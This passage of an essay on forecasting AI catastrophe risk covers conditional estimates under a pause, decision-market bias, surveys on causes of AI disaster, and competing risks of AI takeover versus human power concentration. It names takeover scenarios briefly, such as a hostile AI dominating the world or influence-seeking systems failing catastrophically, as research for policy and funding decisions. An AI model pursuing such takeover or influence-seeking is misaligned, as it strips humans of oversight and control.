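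Other replies question the speeds. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research needs time as well as computing power. If an experiment takes a week, more chips won't shorten it, so compressing a year's progress into a day would require avoiding almost every such delay. Risk also depends on how well developers understand alignment. They might understand it far better in 2040 than in 2030, and a fast race that starts with good methods could be safer than a slow one that starts without them.

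Davidson is nevertheless sympathetic to the plan, and thinks it reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. The objection mainly shows that two pauses of equal length can have very different effects, depending on what accumulates during them.

### Decision markets

Betting markets, like surveys, can produce such estimates. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces the idea of decision markets to an article he published in 1999. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if some outcome occurs after a government or company takes a particular action. If the action isn't taken, they get their money back. A second market covers the case where the action isn't taken. The two prices estimate the outcome's probability if the action is taken and if it isn't. Hanson proposed using them to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy.

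But the prices are ordinary conditional probabilities. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives an example very close to a pause: a climate treaty that has no effect on emissions. If emissions rise, the climate changes in frightening ways and voters demand the treaty, so emissions are more likely to have risen in worlds that sign it. Well-informed traders will price this in, and the useless treaty will appear to increase emissions.

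In 2022, a play-money prediction market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks this is probably because a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and escalation. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to take other risks. The prices can't show how much of the difference comes from the no-fly zone itself and how much from what declaring it would reveal.

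In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that this can happen but thinks it is rare and avoidable. He argues that it arises only when decision-makers act on information that the prices lack. That is true of the invented pause, since governments pause more often when alignment is hard. If traders knew that alignment was hard, the prices would be 50% with a pause and 80% without. If they knew it was easy, the prices would be 5% and 10%. Pausing would look better in both cases. Hanson would therefore let officials trade on what they know, or let market prices determine the decision, and would measure prices just before an announced decision time.

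Dynomight uses two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* to show that putting the market in charge is not enough. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the more expensive contract gets flipped, and holders of the other contract get a refund. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn more about coin B will pay more for B. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price collapses, A is flipped instead, and they get their money back. If B always lands heads, they win.

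Bolton Bailey ran the experiment and revealed coin B's nature a day before the market closed. Before the reveal, traders bid B far above A, although the final prices were right. Hanson agrees that such early prices are badly biased. The bias arises when people set prices, then learn something new, and then decide. If nobody knows when the decision will come, Hanson would hold a market at each possible moment and include waiting as an option.

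*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias survives even then. Its example is a stimulus package that would soften a possible recession. If the market approves the package, each trader learns that other traders expect a crisis. Traders therefore forecast worse outcomes given approval, and the market may reject a helpful policy. The bias is largest when information is scattered and nobody is sure how the economy is doing, which is when a market should be most useful. The same bias would affect a market's decision on a pause if traders took approval as a sign that others had seen alarming evidence about AI.

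Evidence from real organisations is limited. Ford once ran markets on whether customers would like proposed car features, conditional on the company testing them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders saw a decision to test a feature as a sign of hidden merit, but it treats the case as circumstantial evidence.

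Hanson's remedies look hard to apply to an AI pause. Officials may rely on secret tests of AI systems, several governments may decide at different times, and a treaty may take years to negotiate. Traders can't collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct, so a market would have to use a substitute, such as serious AI incidents within five years, which might not track the risk of extinction.

### Randomised decisions

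A coin flip can break the link between the action and whatever usually prompts it, as in a medical trial. But suppose governments in the pause example follow a coin flip in only 5% of futures and behave as before in the rest, and traders' bets count whether or not a coin flip decided. The risk given a pause falls only from 41% to 39.7%, and the risk given no pause rises only from 38% to 38.2%. Pausing still looks harmful because most pauses still happen for the usual reasons.

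If bets stood only when the coin decided, the prices would be correct, at 27.5% and 45%. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes an extreme version that cancels 99.9% of markets and decides at random in the remaining 0.1%. Decision-makers could then use the prices freely in the cancelled cases. The stakes would have to be a thousand times as large to make the research worth a trader's time, so a sponsor who would normally offer $10,000 would offer $10 million and nearly always get it back.

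Critics reply that this makes it cheap to influence decisions. Suppose officials follow the prices 80% of the time and only 1% of markets count. A company that wants a contract could then commit nearly 160 times the contract's value to pushing up its own price and still break even on average, because it would rarely have to pay for its losing bets. Defenders answer that traders could bet correspondingly more against the company. A commenter raised a more basic objection, that randomising works only for actions by people who agree to randomise. An American company could not use it to learn what a Chinese pause would do.

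Hanson would rather block a few changes at random than force through unwanted ones, and suggests rejecting about 5% of those that would otherwise have gone ahead. In the pause example, separate bets on the blocked pauses would give a risk of 66%, compared with 41% for pauses that went ahead. A pause therefore lowers risk by 25 percentage points in the worlds whose governments want one.

A government is unlikely to decide on a pause at random, but the outcomes of some close votes are nearly random. Hanson has proposed election markets in which bets count only if the result is very close. Similarly, bets in a market on a pause bill could count only if the bill passed or failed by a vote or two. However, a narrow result can have effects of its own. For example, a pause that barely passed might be easier to repeal.

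### What to ask a forecaster

A survey could ask forecasters to imagine that on 1 March 2027 a lottery unconnected with AI decides whether the United States halts training runs above a stated size for three years. They would give the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the lottery orders the halt and if it doesn't. Because the lottery's result gives no information about how hard alignment is or how frightened officials are, the difference between the two answers estimates the effect of the halt. If the survey instead asked "What is the risk if the United States pauses?", forecasters could infer other things from the fact that it paused, such as that alignment is hard or that officials are frightened.

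A pause imposed by lottery would lack the political support that a pause usually has, and might collapse sooner. For a treaty, forecasters could more realistically be asked about ratification that succeeds or fails by a single vote. The question should also be about something governments can do, such as signing an agreement with stated terms. Forecasters could then estimate the chance that the agreement breaks down in each period and the risk after a breakdown, including the effect of any chips accumulated by then.

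It helps to ask forecasters about the confounder separately. In the pause example, they need to give only five numbers: the probability that alignment is hard, and the risk with and without a pause in hard and easy worlds. They don't need to estimate how often governments pause in each kind of world. Readers can also substitute their own probability that alignment is hard. An official whose evidence puts that probability at 80% should expect a pause to cut risk from 66% to 41%. The evidence, not the decision to pause, justifies the higher starting figure. With more than one confounder, such as difficulty and competence, forecasters would need to consider the combinations.

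A campaigner also needs to estimate which worlds the extra pauses would happen in. Each additional pause lowers risk by 30 percentage points in a hard world and by 5 in an easy one. A campaign that succeeds mainly when AI already looks alarming could therefore reduce risk several times as much as one that wins the same number of pauses in easy worlds.

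## Conditioning on a catastrophe, or on avoiding AI takeover

Some estimates assume an outcome rather than a step toward it. A forecaster may assume that a catastrophe has happened and ask what caused it, or assume that humanity has avoided AI takeover and ask what else could go wrong. Both conditions divide risk among several causes, so the estimate for one cause can change when only the risk from another has changed.

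### What caused the catastrophe?

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results, published in 2021, are now mainly of historical interest, since the answers predate ChatGPT by two years. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and say how likely each of these scenarios then was:

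- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war, or make one far worse.
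- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But few respondents thought the scenarios equally likely. Almost two thirds gave 10% or less to at least three of them, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

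A scenario's share of catastrophes doesn't show how likely the scenario is. Someone who puts the total risk from AI at 2% and gives misuse half of it thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe from misuse. Someone who puts the total at 60% and gives misuse a tenth thinks the chance is 6%. The second person thinks a catastrophe from misuse is six times as likely, but would look less worried about misuse in a survey of shares.

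A scenario's share can also fall when nothing about the scenario has changed. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the first scenario, the single hostile system, since entering the field. The surveyors suggested that they may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first, without finding this one less plausible.

A risk's share also doesn't show how cheaply money can reduce it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and AI a 2.13% chance. Yet when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, they gave AI the largest part. After the tournament, they divided an imaginary $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, and gave the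 most to nuclear risk. They probably favored AI in the first case because they thought existing budgets neglected it.

The ranking of causes in that tournament also depends on how severe a catastrophe is assumed. Nuclear weapons account for about 44% of the total risk that superforecasters assigned to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and AI for just under a quarter. For extinction, AI's share rises to 38% and nuclear weapons' share falls to about 7%. These shares are approximate because they come from medians of separate questions. A funder who asks what would cause a catastrophe should first decide how many deaths would make an event a catastrophe.

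### Newer questions about causes

In the newest survey of this kind, Kauk put the question to 241 language models. The models named loss of control in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, failures inside organisations in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

Loss of control's share of the risk could be well below 88%, because each model had to pick one cause. A model that gave loss of control 40%, competition 35% and the other two causes 25% between them would pick loss of control every time. The causes also overlap, as Kauk's question acknowledged. Competition might push a company to deploy an AI early and lose control of it, so slowing the race could prevent a catastrophe that the models classed as loss of control. Kauk also doubts that the answers are independent judgments, since 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

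Asking for absolute probabilities avoids part of this problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and asked others how likely human inability to control AI was to do so. Each participant saw only one of these questions, so no individual's answers show both how large they thought the loss-of-control risk was and what share of the total it made up.

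In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), forecasters estimate the probability that an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs. The current estimate is 25%, from 468 forecasters. An earlier snapshot showed 37%, next to a 30% chance that the human population would fall by at least a tenth within a five-year period before 2100. Together these imply a risk of about 11% from AI and 19% from everything else. The later fall to 25% could mean that forecasters cut the risk from AI to about 6% and left the rest unchanged, or that they kept it at 11% but raised the risk from everything else to 33%. The first would be good news and the second very bad news, but we can't tell from the share alone which happened.

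### What happens when takeover becomes less likely

Work on what people might do with AI that obeys them often assumes the second condition, that humanity has avoided AI takeover. Taylor's estimates for Forethought imply a 24% chance of extreme power concentration if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 and no AI takeover occurs.

Suppose that AGI is certain, the risk of takeover is 40%, and a future without takeover has a 24% chance of ending in power concentration. Power concentration can then happen only in the 60% of futures without takeover, so its total probability is 0.6 × 24%, or 14.4%. If alignment research halves takeover risk to 20%, this total rises to 0.8 × 24%, or 19.2%. Power concentration grows from about a quarter of the combined risk to about half, although its probability in a future without takeover is still 24%.

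| | AI takeover | Power concentration | Combined risk | Power concentration's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 14.4% | 54.4% | 26% |
| Research halves takeover risk | 20% | 19.2% | 39.2% | 49% |
| Nobody builds AGI in half of futures | 20% | 7.2% | 27.2% | 26% |

The last row halves takeover risk through a ban that prevents AGI in half of futures. It assumes that those futures would have been of average danger with AGI, and that without it they carry neither risk. Power concentration then becomes half as likely instead of more likely, because its 24% applies only where somebody has built AGI. "Given no takeover" therefore covers both futures where humans control AI and futures without AGI. The table doesn't show that a ban is the better policy, since halving takeover risk could be much harder with a ban than with research, and enforcing a ban might itself concentrate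 power.

### Competing risks

Takeover and power concentration are what medical statisticians call competing risks. *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* defines a competing event as one that makes it impossible for the event of interest to happen afterwards. For example, someone who dies can't later suffer a kidney injury. If a blood pressure treatment prevents deaths from heart disease, more patients live long enough to suffer kidney injuries, so the treatment can appear to damage kidneys even when it doesn't.

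Statisticians call the rise from 14.4% to 19.2% a total effect, meaning the whole change in the event's probability when the competing event can still happen. *Estimating causal effects in the presence of competing events using regression standardisation* explains that a total effect doesn't show how much of the change comes about through the competing event. In this example, all of it does. Someone who cited the 4.8-point rise as a reason to oppose alignment research would be ignoring the 20-point fall in takeover risk that caused it.

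Alignment research might also directly make power concentration more likely, because AI that reliably obeys its operators would be more useful to operators who want to seize power. This effect would cancel the benefit of halving takeover risk if it raised the chance of power concentration given no takeover from 24% to 43%. A smaller rise would still make the research less valuable than it looks when only takeovers are counted.

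The 19.2% also depends on the assumption that futures rescued from takeover by research have the same 24% risk of power concentration as futures that were already safe from takeover. Standard survival analysis makes a similar assumption about patients who drop out of a study, and *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* warns that it doesn't hold when several outcomes compete. It may well fail here too. Forethought expects very fast AI progress to raise the risk of both takeover and coups, so the rescued futures may be unusually prone to power concentration. If their risk were 40%, the total probability of power concentration would rise to 22.4%, and its probability given no takeover would rise from 24% to 28% through the composition effect.

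### Errors in both directions

A funder who counts only takeovers will overvalue preventing them. Halving takeover risk lowers it by 20 percentage points, but lowers the combined risk of takeover or power concentration by only 15.2 points, because 24% of the futures that avoid takeover end in power concentration. The funder may also stop too early, since a 24% risk of power concentration would remain even if research eliminated takeover.

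The opposite error is to value work on power concentration as if humanity were sure to avoid takeover. Suppose one project would cut the chance of power concentration given no takeover from 24% to 18%, and another, at the same cost, would cut takeover risk from 40% to 35%. The first project's cut applies only to the 60% of futures without takeover, so it raises the chance of avoiding both outcomes by 6 × 0.6, or 3.6 points. The takeover project raises that chance by 5 × 0.76, or 3.8 points, so it is slightly better, even though 5 points looks like less than 6. Once takeover risk has fallen to 20%, the first project adds 4.8 points and a further five-point cut in takeover risk still adds 3.8, so the power concentration project is better.

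Progress against takeover therefore makes work on power concentration more valuable. Some of that work, such as passing laws or strengthening courts, takes years, so a funder who expects alignment research to succeed may need to start funding it while takeover is still the larger risk.

Both calculations follow from multiplying the probabilities of surviving each danger, since a good outcome requires surviving them all. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two independent risks, which humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% (0.09 × 0.4) rather than 3.2% (0.04 × 0.8). For an equal percentage-point gain in survival, it is better to work on the danger that humanity is less likely to survive.

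People don't find this intuitive. In the first experiment by Elga and colleagues, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, knowing how likely each disaster was and how far money would reduce that likelihood. They spread the money too evenly. Most of the time they correctly favoured risks that money could reduce a lot, but they gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival.

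The distortion is larger for more pessimistic funders. Assuming that takeover has been avoided inflates the value of later work by a ninth if takeover risk is 10% and by two thirds if it is 40%, and multiplies it by ten if the risk is 90%. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* supposes that somebody solves alignment, then argues that far too few people work on power concentration. A reader who puts takeover risk at 40% should discount the value of that work by 40%, but if the field really is that small, an extra person could still do more good there than in alignment. An 80,000 Hours article with the same title counts the problem among the world's most pressing but ranks AI takeover first.

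Opinion among AI safety leaders has moved in a similar direction. In the organisers' survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards fewer resources for preventing misaligned AI takeover, and nearly all of that lean came from those who expected AGI later. Perhaps this group thinks takeover is less likely, which would make what happens without a takeover more important. They may also have thought that preventing takeover already gets enough resources, since the question was about changes to current spending.

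### War, pandemics and other catastrophes

A catastrophe that AI doesn't cause, such as a war or pandemic, may prevent both takeover and power concentration by ending civilisation before anyone builds AGI. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, and the earlier figures of 40% and 24% apply otherwise. The total risk of takeover is then 36%. Preventing such catastrophes would raise the risk of takeover to 40%, though AI would be no more dangerous.

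Only 45.6% of the futures saved from catastrophe would go on to escape both AI takeover and power concentration, so preventing the catastrophe would raise the chance of a good outcome by about 4.6 points instead of 10. Assuming that AI will go well would therefore overstate the value of a pandemic programme more than twofold. Ignoring wars and pandemics would overstate the value of an AI safety programme by only a ninth, because the ignored risk is smaller.

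This arithmetic applies to catastrophes that end civilisation. More than one smaller catastrophe can happen, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out. For example, an engineered pandemic in 2060 could follow a nuclear war in 2030. Adding up separate forecasts of such disasters can therefore overstate the chance that at least one happens.

AGI could make other catastrophes more or less likely. Forethought suggests that early AI systems may raise the yearly risk of engineered pandemics until superintelligence provides defences. War between great powers may also be most likely just before superintelligence arrives, and less likely once one country dominates or AI helps rivals reach a settlement. If so, delaying superintelligence prolongs the dangerous period.

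Suppose a ten-year delay would lower takeover risk from 40% to 30% and leave the 24% unchanged. The chance of a good outcome would rise from 45.6% to 53.2%. If other catastrophes had a 3% chance of ending civilisation during those ten years, it would rise only to 51.6%. A chance of about 14% would cancel the whole benefit. For an optimist who thinks the delay would lower takeover risk from 4% to 3%, about 1% would be enough. Two people who agree on how dangerous pandemics and wars are could therefore still disagree about delay because they disagree about takeover risk.

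It isn't always clear which catastrophes count as non-AI ones. Forethought's estimate for other catastrophes, 3% on Taylor's figures for 2027, includes pandemics designed with AI's help, which the 2020 survey would probably have counted as misuse. That survey defined a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to cover a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented if people had built one. The surveyors replied that they had meant to include such cases, but couldn't tell whether respondents had. Under that definition, "risk from AI" includes some futures in which people built AI too soon and some in which they built it too late, so a policy that reduces one risk could increase the other.

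## Dividing a budget under different conditions

Suppose a funder can pay for one of three programmes that cost the same:

- Programme 1 campaigns for a pause and raises its chance by 2 percentage points.
- Programme 2 does safety research for a world that doesn't pause, and cuts the risk of catastrophe in that world by 1.5 points.
- Programme 3 trains the regulators who would manage a pause, and cuts the risk under a pause by 5 points.

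The funder puts the chance of a pause at 10%, and the risk of catastrophe at 15% with a pause and 55% without one. The 15% is Kokotajlo's estimate for AI 2040's Plan A, and the 10% is within the scenario's range for the plan's chances. The 55% and the programmes' effects are illustrative. Total risk is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 55%, or 51%.

| Fall in risk (points) | Over all futures | Assuming no pause | Assuming a pause |
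|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Programme 2 | 1.35 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Programme 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

Programme 1 moves 2% of futures from a 55% risk to a 15% risk, which lowers overall risk by 0.02 × 40, or 0.8 percentage points. Programme 2 reduces risk in the 90% of futures without a pause, and programme 3 reduces it in the 10% with one.

Programme 2 is therefore the best purchase, followed by programme 1 and then programme 3. A funder who compared only the numbers in the three descriptions (5, 2 and 1.5 points) would rank the programmes in the reverse order.

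A funder who assumes there will be no pause happens to rank the right programme first here, but would do so however effective the campaign (programme 1) was. Programme 1 overtakes programme 2 once it raises the chance of a pause by more than about 3.4 percentage points (1.35/0.40), but this funder would see no value in it even if it raised the chance by 30 points.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time and shows each programme's effect on total risk, in percentage points.

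| Change | Programme 1 | Programme 2 | Programme 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| A pause has a 5% chance | 0.8 | 1.43 | 0.25 |
| A pause has a 30% chance | 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Risk without a pause is 85% | 1.4 | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| A pause causes only half of the 40-point gap | 0.4 | 1.35 | 0.5 |

Programme 3 is the best choice when the chance of a pause is above about 23%. Programme 1 is never the best of the three, whatever the starting chance. It beats programme 2 only when a pause is at least 47% likely, and at those probabilities programme 3 is worth more than 2 points.

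Programme 1, the campaign, is the better choice if the risk without a pause is above 82.5%, because each extra pause then reduces risk by much more. Someone nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore fund the campaign, while someone who shares the funder's risk estimate of 55% should fund the research, even if they agree about how well each programme works.

The last row allows for confounding, since worlds where a pause happens may be safer to begin with. If the pause itself causes only half of the gap, the campaign saves 0.4 points and would have to raise the chance of a pause by 6.75 points to match programme 2.

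### Splitting a larger budget

A funder with more money can spread it, because the first grant in an area usually achieves more than the fifth. Suppose the funder can make six equal grants, and each further grant to the same programme achieves half as much as the one before. Successive grants then cut total risk by about 1.35, 0.68 and 0.34 points for programme 2; 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 points for programme 1; and 0.5 and 0.25 points for programme 3. The best six grants are three to programme 2, two to programme 1 and one to programme 3, which together cut total risk by about 4.1 points.

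A funder who assumed no pause would give all six grants to programme 2 and cut total risk by only 2.7 points. One who assumed a pause would give all six to programme 3 and cut total risk by 1 point. Assuming no pause loses none of the possible benefit when there is one grant to make, but about a third of it when there are six.

The problem affects even a small donor who makes only one grant. If other funders have already made three grants to programme 2, a fourth is worth about 0.17 points, and the donor would do better to start programme 1 or programme 3.

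The programmes also affect one another's value. If programme 3 lowers the risk under a pause to 10%, a pause removes more risk, so the first grant to programme 1's campaign is worth 0.9 points instead of 0.8. If programme 2 succeeds, the campaign is worth slightly less, because there is less risk left for a pause to remove.

### Playing to your outs

Some people who think catastrophe is very likely plan only for the worlds in which humanity could still survive. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, takes this idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost always lose by trying to limit the damage, so it is better to work out which cards could still win the game (the player's "outs") and plan for drawing one of them.

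Ladish was answering a post in which Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim for "death with dignity", by which he meant raising the log odds of survival. The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of survival divided by the probability of doom. They rise whenever the probability of survival does, so both measures rank actions with known effects in the same order. The change of scale is mainly for morale. Doubling a 0.1% chance of survival adds only a tenth of a percentage point but raises the log odds about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Ladish accepts the goal of raising the log odds but finds talk of dying demotivating.

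Planning only for worlds where survival is possible is harmless if the other worlds are lost whatever anyone does and nobody can turn a lost world into a winnable one. Replacing "survival is possible" with "my plan can work" can distort the comparison between plans. Suppose there is a 20% chance that today's alignment methods can be made reliable, and nobody can change that. A research programme would save the world half the time if they can and never if they can't, so its overall chance of success is 10%. A campaign for a ban would save the world 15% of the time either way. Assuming that the methods can be made reliable makes research look far better, at 50% against 15%, even though the ban is more likely to succeed overall, at 15% against 10%. The assumption would be harmless only if worlds without reliable methods were lost even with a ban. The ban's overall chance of success would then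 be 3%, compared with 10% for research.

Ladish distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". A person can sensibly work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts are unlikely to come together. For example, suppose survival requires a good alignment method, a competent government and a company willing to use the method, and each of the last two independently has a 20% chance. Raising the chance of a good method by ten points then raises the chance of survival by 0.4 points. A researcher choosing between two projects on the method can assume that the government and the company will do their part. But that assumption makes the benefit look like 10 points, 25 times its real size, so the researcher could not use that figure to argue for money that might otherwise go to pandemic preparedness.

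Making an out more likely can also be better than preparing for it. If every future without a pause ended in catastrophe, a pause would be the funder's only out and programme 2 would be worthless. A funder who assumed a pause might pay for programme 3, which would still save 0.5 points, but programme 1 would save 0.02 × 85, or 1.7 points.

Yudkowsky warns about people who make such assumptions freely. He endorsed a reader's summary of the mistake, in which someone decides that all is lost if things are as they appear, feels entitled to believe something more hopeful, and then adopts several hopeful assumptions that they would never bet on. If each assumption is independent and has a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 2.7% for three assumptions and about 0.2% for five. A plan that is certain to work given three such assumptions looks like a certainty to someone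 who has made them, but it is only about half as likely to work as a plan that has a 5% chance with no assumptions.

He advises keeping the most accurate picture of the world one can, however bad, and looking for ideas that would work in many situations. If a plan must depend on luck, it should depend on one piece of luck that is unusually likely. Ladish agrees about facing the facts, and says that people who have no real outs should spend their time looking for some instead of settling for the nearest thing to one.

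Nobody knows all the outs, which is a reason to avoid drastic plans. Suppose the outs a planner knows about give humanity a 2% chance and those nobody has noticed give it another 5%. A gamble that doubled the first figure and halved the second would lower the total from 7% to 6.5%, but to the planner it would seem to double humanity's chances.

### Selective optimism

AI 2040's Plan A describes one favourable future in detail, so it invites the same suspicion. Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, published his remaining objections under the title "Selective Optimism". Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Ngo considers the scenario an optimistic forecast, which makes it hard to tell which events its authors want and which they included for realism.

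Ngo's main example is the ending, in which humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040. This could be the best outcome the authors can imagine, or the best they think politicians would accept. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover and fears that people who read only the title will think even safety advocates want AI in charge by 2040. Mowshowitz says the authors would also prefer a slower handover.

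The scenario also combines a hopeful assumption, that a far-reaching treaty is achievable, with a gloomy one, that the United States and China will deeply distrust each other. Ngo expects AI to cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders become cautious, and worries that describing a race as the default helps to bring one about. Mowshowitz answers that a scenario without the rivalry would strike most readers as unrealistic. If Ngo is right that such descriptions affect what happens, publishing an estimate of the chance of a pause can change that chance.

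Another critic, Séb Krier, complained that such scenarios pile up disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and then use them to justify disruptive policies. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project concedes that it blurred description and recommendation and wishes it had done better, though it had published a separate list of assumptions to help. It defends the format by arguing that most AI policy papers avoid real claims about the future. It also compares Plan A to the plans for the Normandy landings, which were indispensable even though the planners knew events would depart from them.

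Mowshowitz adds that every future, including the one that happens, contains unlikely events. That is a good reply to anyone who rejects a scenario merely for being improbable, but it gives a funder no reason to expect the particular unlikely events that Plan A needs.

A stronger defence is that the plan might survive the failure of some of its parts. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, calls it "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation". A plan with five independent parts, each with a 60% chance of success, has an 8% chance of working if it needs all five and a 34% chance if any four are enough. Readers who multiply the probabilities of every detail in a scenario assume that every detail is necessary.

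It also matters whether the hopeful assumptions are about choices or luck. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that benefits them. This is a reasonable way to advise an American president, who controls many of those choices. Because a private funder doesn't control them, it has to estimate how likely the president is to make them and how much a grant could change that likelihood.

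Friedman makes the objection more sharply in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation" that the policy requires. Friedman thinks China would want access to American research and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Inspections could show whether a country had broken the deal but would not give it a reason to stay in. Friedman would start with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for".

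Friedman reports a 48% chance that the deal fails within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15%. If 48% of deals fail and the overall risk is 15%, the average risk after a failure is at most about 31% (0.15/0.48), even if deals that hold are safe. Yet Plan A accepts that a failed deal could easily be more dangerous than no deal. Perhaps the figures come from different people, or many failures are mild, or the 15% assumes a deal that mostly holds.

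The answer would change the budget. If the 15% applies only to deals that hold, and failed deals leave the risk at 55%, the average risk after signing is about 34%. Programme 1 is then worth 0.4 points instead of 0.8.

### The dispute over P(doom)

So far the funder has taken the risk figures as given, but some critics think nobody should base decisions on them. P(doom) usually means a person's overall probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that forecasters have only three ways to justify such a number, and that all three fail for AI.

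Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement to estimate the risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI. They cannot count similar past events, as car insurers do, because there are none. They also cannot calculate the risk from a trusted theory, which partly works for asteroid strikes because they are purely physical, since nobody has such a theory for technology and governance. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

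A good track record doesn't settle who is right, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggerated estimates of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. They also suspect that forecasts of AI risk tend to be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it.

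Their objection concerns governments, which must be able to justify costly rules to the people who bear the costs. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, which would include the funder in this example. But their doubts apply to conditional estimates as much as to totals, because there is no past record of risk "given a pause" either.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. Suppose a shared bias has made every risk figure in the example ten times too high, including the cuts that programmes 2 and 3 achieve. The three gains fall to 0.08, 0.135 and 0.05 points, but their order doesn't change. The funder would still choose the right AI programme but might be badly wrong to prefer AI to pandemics. Errors that affect only some of the inputs matter more when choosing between AI programmes, as the earlier table shows.

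Yudkowsky objects to P(doom) for a different reason. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, because the answer shows how they think the problem works. It also includes the actions someone might take, which P(doom) leaves out.

Other researchers saw problems with Yudkowsky's question. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and the options range from a treaty to a change in how AI companies behave. Several policies might be enough together even if none is enough alone. The main problem is that every policy leaves some risk. None of the funder's three programmes would prevent extinction, so the funder can't use the question to choose between them.

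Some of the same researchers defended using probabilities, but they rely on many separate ones. The researcher who separates the risk with scheming from the risk without it also considers the risk if a leading company has a three-year lead. Another compares worlds like Greenblatt's Plan A with worlds like his Plan D when choosing what to work on. They still consider it reasonable to ask for an overall chance of AI takeover, provided the asker specifies which event they mean, because takeover, extinction and the loss of everything valuable may have quite different probabilities.

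A proposed compromise was to estimate the risk from building superintelligence soon with present techniques separately from the overall risk. One researcher feared that this would cause new confusion because people would quote the first figure as a forecast. It could be much too high for that, since developers will probably use different techniques by the time they build superintelligence. The split is useful only if people state the condition whenever they quote the figure.

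### Reporting risk by policy

A single P(doom) of 51% is nearly useless for deciding how to divide the budget. The funder needs the probability that each policy will be implemented, the risk if it is, and how much a given sum spent on each programme would change those figures. With separate estimates, a reader who disagrees with one can replace it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) comes fairly close to this format, though it covers a different danger. In it, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again under each of thirteen assumptions about what AI could do, and for some of these with safeguards in place.

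| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
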